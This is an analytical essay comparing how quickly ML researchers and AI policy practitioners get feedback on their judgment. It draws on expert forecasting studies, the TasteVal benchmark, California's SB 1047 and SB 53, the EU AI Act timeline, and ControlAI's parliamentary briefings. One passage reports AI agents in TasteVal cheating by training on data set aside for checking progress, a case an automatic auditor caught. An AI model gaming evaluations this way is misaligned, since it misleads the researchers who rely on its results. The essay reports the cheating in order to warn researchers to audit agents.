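The experts' vote was no more accurate than chance, but 45 pairs are too few to show that experts have no skill, or even that the model is better than they are on these topics. A panel would need 30 correct answers to beat chance by the usual standard, and a panel whose true accuracy was 60 percent would reach 30 only about one time in five. The model got 29 right, and its lead of seven pairs over the experts could be luck.

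The panel was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, which does count against a high level of skill. If each expert were right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority of five would be right 68 percent of the time, or on about 31 pairs. An individual accuracy of 55 percent fits the data much better, because the majority would then be right 59 percent of the time. The experts could still be individually more accurate than that if they tended to make the same mistakes.

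The experts seem to have shared some impressions of what a good idea looks like, and those impressions did not predict the results. An expert agreed with the majority of their panel 75.1 percent of the time. A comparison with guessing is more useful than the one Wen, Si and colleagues make with reviewer agreement on conference papers. Each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time. The experts agreed somewhat more often than that, and luck would not readily produce the difference over 45 pairs. Mathematical complexity may be one thing that misled them, since they often chose the more mathematical idea on pairs where it had done worse.

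The best experts' 60 percent score is not evidence of skill, because the team picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs it used to score them. If five people each judged nine pairs (the average per topic) by flipping a coin, the best of them would be expected to get about 69 percent right. Real experts' answers overlap more, which narrows the gap between the best and the rest, but not enough to make 60 percent a sign of skill. A fair test would pick the best expert on one set of pairs and score them on another.

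The model's results on the full test set are much firmer. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 pairs, with a margin of error of about two points. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had scored close to 50 percent. This suggests that the descriptions of the ideas contain what Kahneman and Klein call valid cues, and that the experts had trouble learning them. The model learned from 6,000 labelled comparisons, and a researcher who tests four ideas a year would need 1,500 years to see as many.

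However, these labels carry over the faults of the published papers they come from. If a paper compared its new method with a badly tuned baseline, the reported result still counts as the correct answer. A model trained on such pairs may learn which ideas win in papers, which aren't always the ones that work. Wen, Si and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas. It got 63.6 percent right, but with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

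### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Those unpublished ideas came from a project in which Si and colleagues compared expert ratings of research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Experts first rated proposals for new prompting methods (ways of phrasing requests to a language model), some written by human researchers and the others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team then assigned 43 of the proposals at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. A pool of 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a human or the AI.

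The table gives the average ratings out of ten, followed by the correlation between an idea's rating before and its rating after.

| Rating | 19 human ideas, before and after | Correlation | 24 AI ideas, before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65, 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.17 |
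| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38, 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas started well ahead but fell much further than the human ones on every rating, and they finished slightly behind, a gap that could be due to chance. The correlations matter more for research taste. On average, the raters were roughly right about how exciting and effective the human ideas would prove, but their ratings barely predicted which of those ideas would do well.

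With so few ideas, the true correlations are uncertain. For the overall rating of human ideas, the data are consistent with a correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The two sets of ratings also came from different people, and random differences between raters push the measured correlation towards zero. The study could therefore have missed a modest but useful ability to rank ideas.

The reviewers' comments suggest why proposals are hard to rate. People reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting success would be. Nearly all the reviewers who saw results commented on performance, and they noticed missing baselines, high running costs and poor choices of metric that earlier raters had overlooked. Practical obstacles contributed less to the drop in scores. Six of the AI proposals had promised studies with human evaluators, which the researchers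 replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell much further than those of the human ideas.

### Opinions in place of outcomes

Because research outcomes take so long, Olah suggests writing a list of research ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from one to ten, and discussing the disagreements. He describes this as a quick proxy for months of work. A mentor can rate ten ideas in an hour, so the main uncertainty is how noisy the ratings are.

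For some AI safety research, agreement between researchers may be the best feedback available. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that such research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems or working out whether a model is being deceptive, and that researchers have no ready way to check the answers. The study therefore used agreement between researchers as a stand-in for truth. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again.

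At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. If one proposal really is better and researchers err independently, like the two transcript readers in the hearing example, each researcher picks the wrong one about 38 percent of the time. Someone learning from such ratings would need about 17 times as many examples as someone learning from perfect labels, which would cancel much of the gain in speed.

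After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments in which a researcher was highly confident. This implies an error rate of 20 percent, at which a learner would need a little under three times as many ratings. The improvement is uncertain because it is based on 65 comparisons. Discussion alone did not produce the improvement, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent afterwards.

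Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. An experiment could settle many of those disagreements, but a mentor's rating only adds another opinion. In another 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment will settle.

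Mentors from the same lab can also make the same mistakes, so ratings from five of them are not fully independent. Olah warns that a researcher's taste probably owes a lot to the people around them, and recommends asking how that community's taste has gone wrong in recent years.

### Choosing experiments when the score is clear

The evidence is more encouraging for tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks from typical AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a researcher, either a person or an AI model, tries to get the best score within 40 hours of running time on a single H100 AI processor. The researcher decides what to run and what to conclude. A separate AI agent, the same for every researcher, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at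 programming.

The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human benchmark. Those attempts contained an average of 49 proposed experiments, and the median expert worked for 67 hours. This means people proposed a new experiment roughly every hour and a half.

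Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, used processor time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts it was compared with. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score, the model would typically have needed about 17. The margin around the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. The model ran about 24 experiments per attempt, half as many as the experts proposed. Its final scores were closer to the experts', with 1.14 times their improvement over a simple starting point.

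This is evidence about the environment as well as the model. With the same programmer and the same processor, GPT-4 from 2023 was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. If luck mostly decided how experiments turned out, better choices could not have made that much difference. Choosing experiments on tasks like these therefore passes the test of validity, and the results come quickly enough to learn from.

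A little evidence suggests that people learn even within a single attempt. An AI monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague for the coding agent to carry out. The experts had 69 percent fewer rejections per proposal in the last ten hours of processor time than in the first ten. Writing clear instructions is a basic skill, but quick, specific feedback appears to have improved it within days.

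The experts were more careful than the models to check whether an improvement was real, which gives a researcher more reliable results to learn from. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, and it often put several training runs into one experiment, where people usually changed one thing at a time.

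These tasks give much better feedback than most research does. Each score took under ten minutes to compute, had little noise and measured exactly what the task asked for. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method from two models, which had to invent their own measures of progress. The models' efficiency fell by more than half, although with four tasks that could be chance. TasteVal also didn't require anyone to decide whether the problem was worth solving.

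### What AI agents speed up and what they leave slow

In the study by Si and colleagues, a person took about 103 hours to test one idea. AI agents can now do much of that work. In TasteVal, an attempt by an AI model took a median of 48 hours from start to finish. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

By speeding up projects, agents could also give researchers more feedback on their strategic judgments. Suppose agents let a researcher finish 20 small projects a year instead of four. Someone who picks the better project 65 percent of the time could then demonstrate that skill in about four years instead of 21. For ideas that a small experiment can settle, researchers may come to get frequent feedback on their choice of project, as they do on their choice of experiment.

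Agents help less where the delay comes from something other than labour. They do not make a long training run finish sooner, and the optimiser results show why long runs on large models matter. Other researchers still need time to find out whether a method helps them. Agents also cannot run experiments on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Agents also introduce wrong labels. Two faithful implementations of the same description can differ in small ways that change the score. In some TasteVal attempts, agents cheated, most often by training on data set aside for checking progress. An automatic auditor, backed by human checks, found this in none of the official submissions from the newest models but in up to 10 percent of those from some earlier ones. Without an auditor, a researcher would see only a surprisingly good result. Researchers therefore have to use some of the time that agents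 save them to check the agents' work.

Delegating work to an agent can also mean that researchers make fewer of the judgments they would have learned from. A researcher who lets an agent choose the experiments sees many more results, but few of them test the researcher's own choices. Writing down a prediction before the agent reports takes little effort and would let the results test the researcher's judgment again.

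### How far the contrast between the careers goes

At the tactical level, an ML researcher has a large advantage over someone who must wait for policy outcomes. Hundreds of times a year, the researcher can guess why a training run failed, change one thing and see whether the guess was right. Even after allowing for shared code and random seeds, moderate skill at choosing experiments could show within one to three years. Someone who sees two policy outcomes a year would need 43 years to show the same level of skill.

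Most of that advantage disappears at the strategic level. Four projects a year give a researcher only twice as many results as two policy outcomes give a practitioner, and neither can rely on waiting for proof. The direct tests are consistent with this, though their samples were small. Experienced researchers could barely predict which ideas would work, if at all.

ML researchers still have one advantage over people who work in governance, which is that they can retest old decisions. Anyone with enough computing power can compare an idea rejected in 2023 with the one that won, but nobody can rerun a legislative vote under the original conditions. Through such comparisons, researchers learned years late that they had been testing new optimisers against a badly tuned AdamW. But they rarely retest rejected ideas, and in work on the risks of future AI systems they often have nothing to go back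 and measure.

Someone who moves into ML research for its fast feedback should therefore expect to get better quickly at running experiments, but only slowly, if at all, at judging which research matters. After ten years, their hunches about a strange training curve deserve a good deal of trust, but they still need arguments to support their hunches about where the field should go next, as a governance practitioner would.

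## Why a policy outcome says little about the judgment behind it

On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models. Anyone who had worked to pass the bill could see the outcome that day, but it was much harder for them to tell whether it would have become law without their work, and harder still to tell whether it would make anyone safer.

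Adoption, contribution and benefit are three different outcomes. People often confuse them, for example when an organisation lists a law it supported among its achievements. Adoption is a matter of public record. Contribution depends on what would have happened if the person had done something else, which nobody can begin to work out until the policy decision has been made. Benefit depends on what would have happened without the law, and it cannot appear until the law takes effect and people change what they do.

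Researchers can sometimes measure a policy's effects well without anyone learning who got it passed, for instance when many states adopt the same rule in different years. That would show that the policy was good. Showing that a practitioner's decision to work on it did good also requires knowing how much they contributed to its passage.

### Most campaigns change nothing

Even a policy's adoption is weak evidence of good judgment, because most campaigns fail and success depends on many things besides judgment. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in US federal politics for four years. They chose lobbying organisations at random, weighted towards the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each what issue they had worked on most recently, so the sample included obscure issues, such as payment rates for clinical social workers, as well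 as famous ones.

| Result | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Someone who always predicted that nothing would change would have been right on 69 percent of the issues after two years and 59 percent after four. Practitioners who try to block bad bills will therefore win most of the time whatever they do, while those who try to pass good bills will usually lose. The outcome also depends on when it is measured, since policy had changed on 30 issues after two years and on 40 after four.

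The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on only 52 percent of the 64 issues for which Baumgartner and colleagues could make the comparison. The president's position, over which most advocates have little influence, mattered far more than money. In the study's statistical model, a side defending an existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but only a 29 percent chance if it was.

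In the model, moving a side that wanted change from poor to ample resources relative to the other side (from the 20th to the 80th percentile) raised the chance of some change within two years from 17 to 32 percent. Nobody has measured the effect of good judgment in this way, but as a rough guide, suppose it helps as much as that and half of all advocates have it. A win would then raise the chance that an advocate has good judgment only from 50 to 65 percent, and a loss would lower it only to 45 percent.

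Distinguishing a success rate of 32 percent from one of 17 percent takes about 57 independent campaigns, by the method used earlier for the staffer's predictions. Someone who ran three two-year campaigns at a time would need 38 years, and probably longer, because one election can decide several campaigns at once. The sample dates from 1999 to 2002 and leans towards issues that involved Congress, so the odds may be different in AI policy or in state legislatures, but they would have to be very different for a few wins or losses to be informative.

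### Similar campaigns, opposite results

In 2011 the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review why foundations find it hard to tell whether the advocacy they pay for is working. They compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades, and hundreds of millions of dollars, on research, coalitions, media work and grassroots organising. They worked out the policy in advance and brought potential opponents such as small businesses into talks, and in 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Supporters of cap and trade, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits, did many of the same things for more than a decade. They had the support of large businesses and of a former vice president whose film had won an Oscar, but their legislation never reached the Senate floor.

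Teles and Schmitt thought that luck might explain most of the difference, though they allowed that one campaign might have been more skilful. Comparing the campaigns doesn't easily reveal the deciding factor, even though both faced the same Congress and president. The issues differed, and the two bills competed for the same senators' time, so the success of one may have contributed to the failure of the other. Whether the climate campaign appears to have worked may also depend on when the question is asked, because Congress passed a large climate law based on subsidies in 2022 and cut much of it back in 2025.

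Years of policy work may also produce no visible progress before everything changes within weeks. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives examples of this irregular timing. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Restrictions on cigarette advertising came nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer.

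Teles later compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day, in an interview published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Advocates need to have a bullet ready, but their success depends mostly on the spin. If the comparison is taken literally, someone who stayed ready every day for 40 years would have a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so nearly half of equally well-prepared advocates would never succeed.

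A lesson drawn from a successful campaign can stop being true because the success leads others to copy the tactic or opponents to counter it. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. Public interest lawsuits were new and powerful in the 1970s, until their targets organised and learned to fight back. Early wins are also hard to interpret. A modest law may be a step towards a stronger one, but it may also alert opponents, exhaust supporters or persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

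Finally, many people share the credit. Baumgartner and colleagues counted an average of 23 significant participants per issue, and everyone on the same side gets the same result, including those whose work made no difference. Health reform owed something both to Dartmouth College research on controlling costs and to political organising that was not about health. Teles and Schmitt observe that after any legislative success, several groups will claim to have been the decisive force.

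### Who trains the evaluator?

Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on trained judgment, and that no general method can replace it. They advised funders to pay less attention to individual campaigns and more to whether an organisation can read a political situation, adapt to its opponents and earn the trust of people who matter. Their ideal evaluator resembles a foreign intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from official statistics, insiders and known lies.

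It is not obvious how anyone would acquire this judgment. Shanteau put intelligence analysts on his list of poor performers. If a campaign's outcome is weak evidence about the people who ran it, it is also weak evidence about the evaluator who recommended them. Teles and Schmitt infer good judgment from success when they write that events have repeatedly vindicated conservative foundations that trusted their staff's judgment, though the rest of their article warns against this kind of inference. In the later interview, Teles said that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

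Evaluators do get usable feedback on some parts of their job. They can predict which organisation a committee's staff will call when a bill starts to advance, or whether a group will change its tactics once opponents can counter them, and find out within months whether they were right. They can also ask several insiders separately which groups have influence and see whether the answers agree, although Teles and Schmitt caution that rivals may judge each other too harshly and friends too kindly. With enough practice, an evaluator could become good at recognising influence and adaptability but still not know how much either contributes to better laws.

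Funders can reduce the role of luck by judging many grants together, as Teles and Schmitt recommend. This helps less than it seems to, because elections and crises affect many grants at once. If the results of 20 grants have an average correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much information as three independent results.

Teles also admires the armed forces' habit of writing after-action reports, which review each operation for lessons. An advocacy group could do the same after every hearing or vote. It would easily learn from such a review if, for example, it had sent an amendment too late for anyone to read, but it would be much less likely to learn whether the amendment would have passed if sent earlier.

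### Was the veto of SB 1047 a failure or groundwork?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely, put safety measures in place before training and commission annual independent audits. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

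Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. On 9 July, Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded SB 53, drawing on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, notify the state of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements.

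An advocate who worked on SB 1047 would have counted that work as a failure in September 2024. A year later, the same work looked like groundwork for SB 53, and Tran (2025) writes in *Governing Frontier AI* that SB 1047's failure shaped SB 53's success. There are at least four other possible explanations for that success.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
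| SB 1047 prepared the way | The veto led to the expert group, whose report shaped SB 53 | Whether Newsom planned such a group before the bill reached him |
| SB 53 asked for less | It dropped the provisions that companies disliked most | Whether Newsom would have signed a similar bill in 2024 |
| Congress failed to act | Newsom's office gave this as a reason for the law | Whether his staff's advice changed as federal bills stalled |
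| Companies had less to lose | Some already published safety frameworks | Whether they lobbied less hard against SB 53 |
| Newsom's political interests changed | Critics doubted the reasons he gave for the veto | Private advice to Newsom in both years |

Political scientists use process tracing for questions like this. They take a single case, list the rival explanations and work out what traces each would have left in documents, dates and people's memories. Then they look for those traces. A trace supports an explanation to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under its rivals.

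If an explanation is true, certain evidence must exist. For the experts' report to have shaped Wiener's bill, it must have been published before he finished the bill. It was, but that would also be true if the report had merely given Newsom an excuse to sign. Other evidence is rare but would nearly settle the matter, such as a memo written just before the veto in which the governor's staff propose an expert group to make the veto easier to accept.

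Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose an investigator considers two explanations equally likely: SB 1047 led Newsom to convene the group, or he would have convened it anyway. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) credits the group's report, but a governor would probably credit a report he had commissioned in either case. If the chance of that credit is 95 percent under the first explanation and 90 percent under the second, the announcement raises the probability of the first only from 50 to 51 percent. If the memo had a 20 percent chance of coming to light under the first explanation and a 2 percent chance under the second, finding it would raise the probability of the first from 50 to 91 percent. Failing to find it would lower that probability only to 45 percent, because such memos rarely come to light.

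The public evidence weakens some explanations, including that SB 53 passed because the companies simply dropped their opposition. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Tran lists all three among the companies that lobbied against SB 53. Other evidence fits the explanation that SB 53 passed because it asked for less. Some individual critics of SB 1047 changed sides, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and they praised the new bill as more balanced. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch".

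Newsom's letter also may not fully explain the veto. He had objected that the bill covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 also applies only to models above a size threshold, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz refused at the time to believe that Newsom found the bill not comprehensive enough. More charitably, Newsom may have minded the threshold less when companies above it only had to disclose information.

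The dates are of little help in working out what role Congress played in the expansion of SB 53. The experts reported in June 2025, the US Senate voted on 1 July to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later. The report, the vote, or both could have prompted him.

Another partial remedy is to compare similar campaigns that differ in the suspected cause. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York had not first vetoed a stronger bill, which suggests that a state can get such a law without a veto. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 had inspired New York's bill, so we can't tell from New York what states would have done without SB 1047.

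On balance, there is good evidence that the veto and the expert group shaped the content of SB 53. The evidence that California would have had no such law without SB 1047 is much weaker. The evidence also doesn't show that starting with a strong bill was the right decision, because nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed a narrow one in 2024. Even the losses may not be final, since Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by September 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

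Process tracing and comparison can correct a practitioner's account of what happened, but they are slow, and they depend on records that the people involved may keep private or write to make themselves look good. After months of work, an investigator has a better explanation of one campaign, but that is still only one result for someone trying to learn which campaigns to start.

### Ten years from proposal to assessment

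A policy's benefits take longer to observe, as the timeline of the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Many of its most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applicants and AI built into products such as medical devices. The dates in the table come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except those in the last two rows, which come from *Article 112* of the Act as adopted.

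| Date | Event | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of general-purpose models | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of these rules begins | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 7.3 |
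| August 2029 | The Commission's first general review is due | 8.3 |
| August 2031 | The Commission's assessment of enforcement is due | 10.3 |

Someone who argued in 2021 for a particular duty on recruitment software will therefore have waited more than six and a half years before any company has to comply with it. If researchers then need two years of data to look for an effect, they won't have it until the end of 2029. Some systems have even later deadlines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 for certain systems meant for public authorities and the end of 2030 for parts of the EU's own large IT systems.

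Legislators originally set the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Council of the EU and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied. The Parliament explained that the necessary standards and support measures had to be in place first.

The postponement gave quick feedback on a narrow judgment. In 2024, legislators allowed two years for the preparations, and by 2026 they had decided that this was not enough. A practitioner who had predicted the delay learned within two years that they were right about the timetable, but learned nothing about whether the duties will do any good. People who helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models also got responses much sooner, but to its text rather than its effects.

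By the time evidence of benefit arrives, it may concern a different technology from the one the law was first written for. The 2021 proposal came out more than a year before ChatGPT and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. It will also be hard to measure the law's effect by comparing stand-alone systems with products. The duties apply to stand-alone systems eight months earlier, so researchers could look for changes that appear there first. But recruitment software and medical devices differ in many other ways, and companies often prepare for a law before it applies to them.

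### Whether a law did any good

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a few months after Newsom signed it, and it already shows that a policy can be adopted without delivering the benefits its advocates wanted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. An advocate who cared mainly about whistleblowers could have celebrated the signing without noticing the change. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, a gap that Wiener called a mistake.

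A law can still be useful if it misses one case. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. On that view, the law could succeed without itself preventing any incidents. Its success would also be hard to judge by counting reported incidents, because a rise could mean that companies have become more open or that their models have become more dangerous.

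Other causes were already pushing companies in the same direction. Anthropic published detailed safety documents before the law required them, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom that same month to count companies that signed the EU code as compliant with California's requirements. If a company publishes a better safety framework in 2026, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to SB 53.

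The law's largest possible benefit would be preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of one is 2 percent a year if the law has no effect and 1 percent if it works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82 percent if the law has no effect and 90 percent if it works. Someone who began at even odds on whether the law worked would, after those ten years, be only 53 percent confident that it did. Even if the law had halved the risk, the people who wrote it would have almost no evidence that it had.

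80,000 Hours warns practitioners that they may doubt whether a policy they helped enact was beneficial, and this can happen even when the harm is visible and counted. Its guide gives the example of the US opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. A staffer who worked on those laws could conclude that they failed, or that many more people would have died without them, and the number of deaths alone cannot show which is true.

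## What the reactions of staff and lawmakers reveal

Practitioners get some feedback long before anyone can tell whether a law did any good. In a meeting with a lawmaker or staffer, they see at once which parts of an explanation confuse the listener, and within days or weeks they learn whether the listener has acted on it. Someone who holds two such meetings a week gets about 100 results a year. That is closer to the number of experiments an ML researcher runs than to the handful of policy outcomes in a governance career, but it is hard to tell which reactions are informative.

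### What each reaction costs

In May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, a researcher named Akash held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. Akash and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Staff seemed open-minded and grateful, but Akash was wary of giving this much weight, because staff are supposed to be kind and would never tell a visitor that a meeting had wasted their time. Akash gave more weight to staff introducing him to colleagues, sharing work their offices were drafting or continuing to send questions afterwards.

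Those reactions are stronger evidence of interest because they demand more of the person. Someone with no interest in the subject loses nothing by nodding, but has good reason not to take up a colleague's time or risk their own reputation on it. The table ranks six common reactions from least to most demanding.

| Reaction | What it costs the person | Why someone unconvinced might still do it |
|---|---|---|
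| Polite interest | Nothing | Courtesy is part of the job |
| A question | A little attention | Curiosity about AI in general |
| A request for draft text | A little time, if they read it | They can ignore it later |
| An introduction | A colleague's time and some goodwill | It passes the visitor on to someone else |
| A public signature | Having to defend it to voters, party and press | Trusted colleagues have already signed |
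| A tabled amendment | Staff time and perhaps the party's displeasure | It attracts attention and will probably fail |

An example with partly invented numbers shows why it matters how much effort a reaction takes. Suppose one office in ten will do serious work on AI risk in the coming year, which is about the share that told Akash they were thinking about legislation. If 98 percent of those offices and 90 percent of the rest are polite to a visitor, a polite reception raises the chance that an office will do the work only from 10 to 11 percent. If half of the offices that will do the work make an introduction, but only 5 percent of the rest do, an introduction raises the chance to 53 percent. Without an introduction, the chance falls only to between 5 and 6 percent, because half of the offices that will do the work never make one.

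The ranking is only a rough guide, because the same reaction can demand more or less of a person depending on where and when it happens. Many congressional staff asked Akash for draft legislation, but one reader replied that staff expect visitors to bring finished text and may rewrite it or throw it away. In such an office, asking for text is closer to politeness than to a serious commitment.

Official statements can also take little effort to make. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a British minister's written answer of 12 November 2025 to a question about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She wrote that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". This was evidently a stock reply, since Parallel Parliament also records another minister answering a different question with exactly the same sentence three weeks later.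 An advocate who saw only the first answer might have taken it as a sign of progress.

### ControlAI's 140 briefings

The fullest public record of such meetings comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its advisers brief British parliamentarians and ask them to sign a short statement. The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

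García Martínez reports on the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About two fifths of the sample were members of the House of Commons, a third sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

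By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an outside assessment co-written by lgonza. About 48.5 percent of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The exact number of meetings behind this rate is unclear. If there were 140 to 160, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 40 and 57 percent.

That margin is right only if each parliamentarian decided independently, and they did not. García Martínez describes supporters introducing her to colleagues, and MPs finding it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed. Even an average correlation of 0.02 between decisions would make 140 meetings only as informative as about 37 independent ones, and double the margin to 16 points.

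The briefings also did not produce all 125 signatures. At the 48.5 percent conversion rate, which excludes anyone who signed by email or before a meeting began, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. lgonza attributes another five to ten to emails from constituents. Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings would give 78 percent and greatly overstate how often briefings led to signatures.

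The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed appears to have risen over time. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) put it at one in three. If both figures count the same kind of meeting, about 23 of the first 70 parliamentarians signed, and about 45 of the next 70 must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5 percent. A jump that large would very rarely happen by chance, though some of the first group may have signed after the first count.

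The advisers probably got better at briefing, since they kept revising their explanation, but García Martínez also describes other changes that would have raised the rate. After 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, the campaign began to spread through their own contacts. More constituents wrote in, and sexualised deepfakes made the harms of AI harder to ignore. Signing also no longer carried the risk that the first signers had taken. The same reaction was therefore weaker evidence of conviction in 2026 than in 2024.

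These figures come from lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclose all this, and they conclude that ControlAI's work deserves more funding. Their count of signatories has some outside support: *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives a figure of more than 125. The conversion rate is harder to check, because MPs' meetings do not appear in public records.

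The accounts differ on when the campaign began. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, which gives about eight signatures a month. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic briefing to November. Counting from September gives about six signatures a month. The choice of start date affects how the campaign's speed compares with that of others, but not the share of listeners who signed.

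### The prediction that nobody would sign

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

She concluded that people starting a campaign can easily give early feedback too much weight, and she now asks whether it came from two, five or twenty people. She will change course on minor points with little evidence, but she wants far more before she gives up a message she considers essential.

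Her point about sample size is sound, and it applies even more strongly to predictions. The staffers and MPs were guessing how their colleagues would behave, rather than reporting that they had seen anyone refuse to sign. People who work in the same building are likely to make the same wrong guess.

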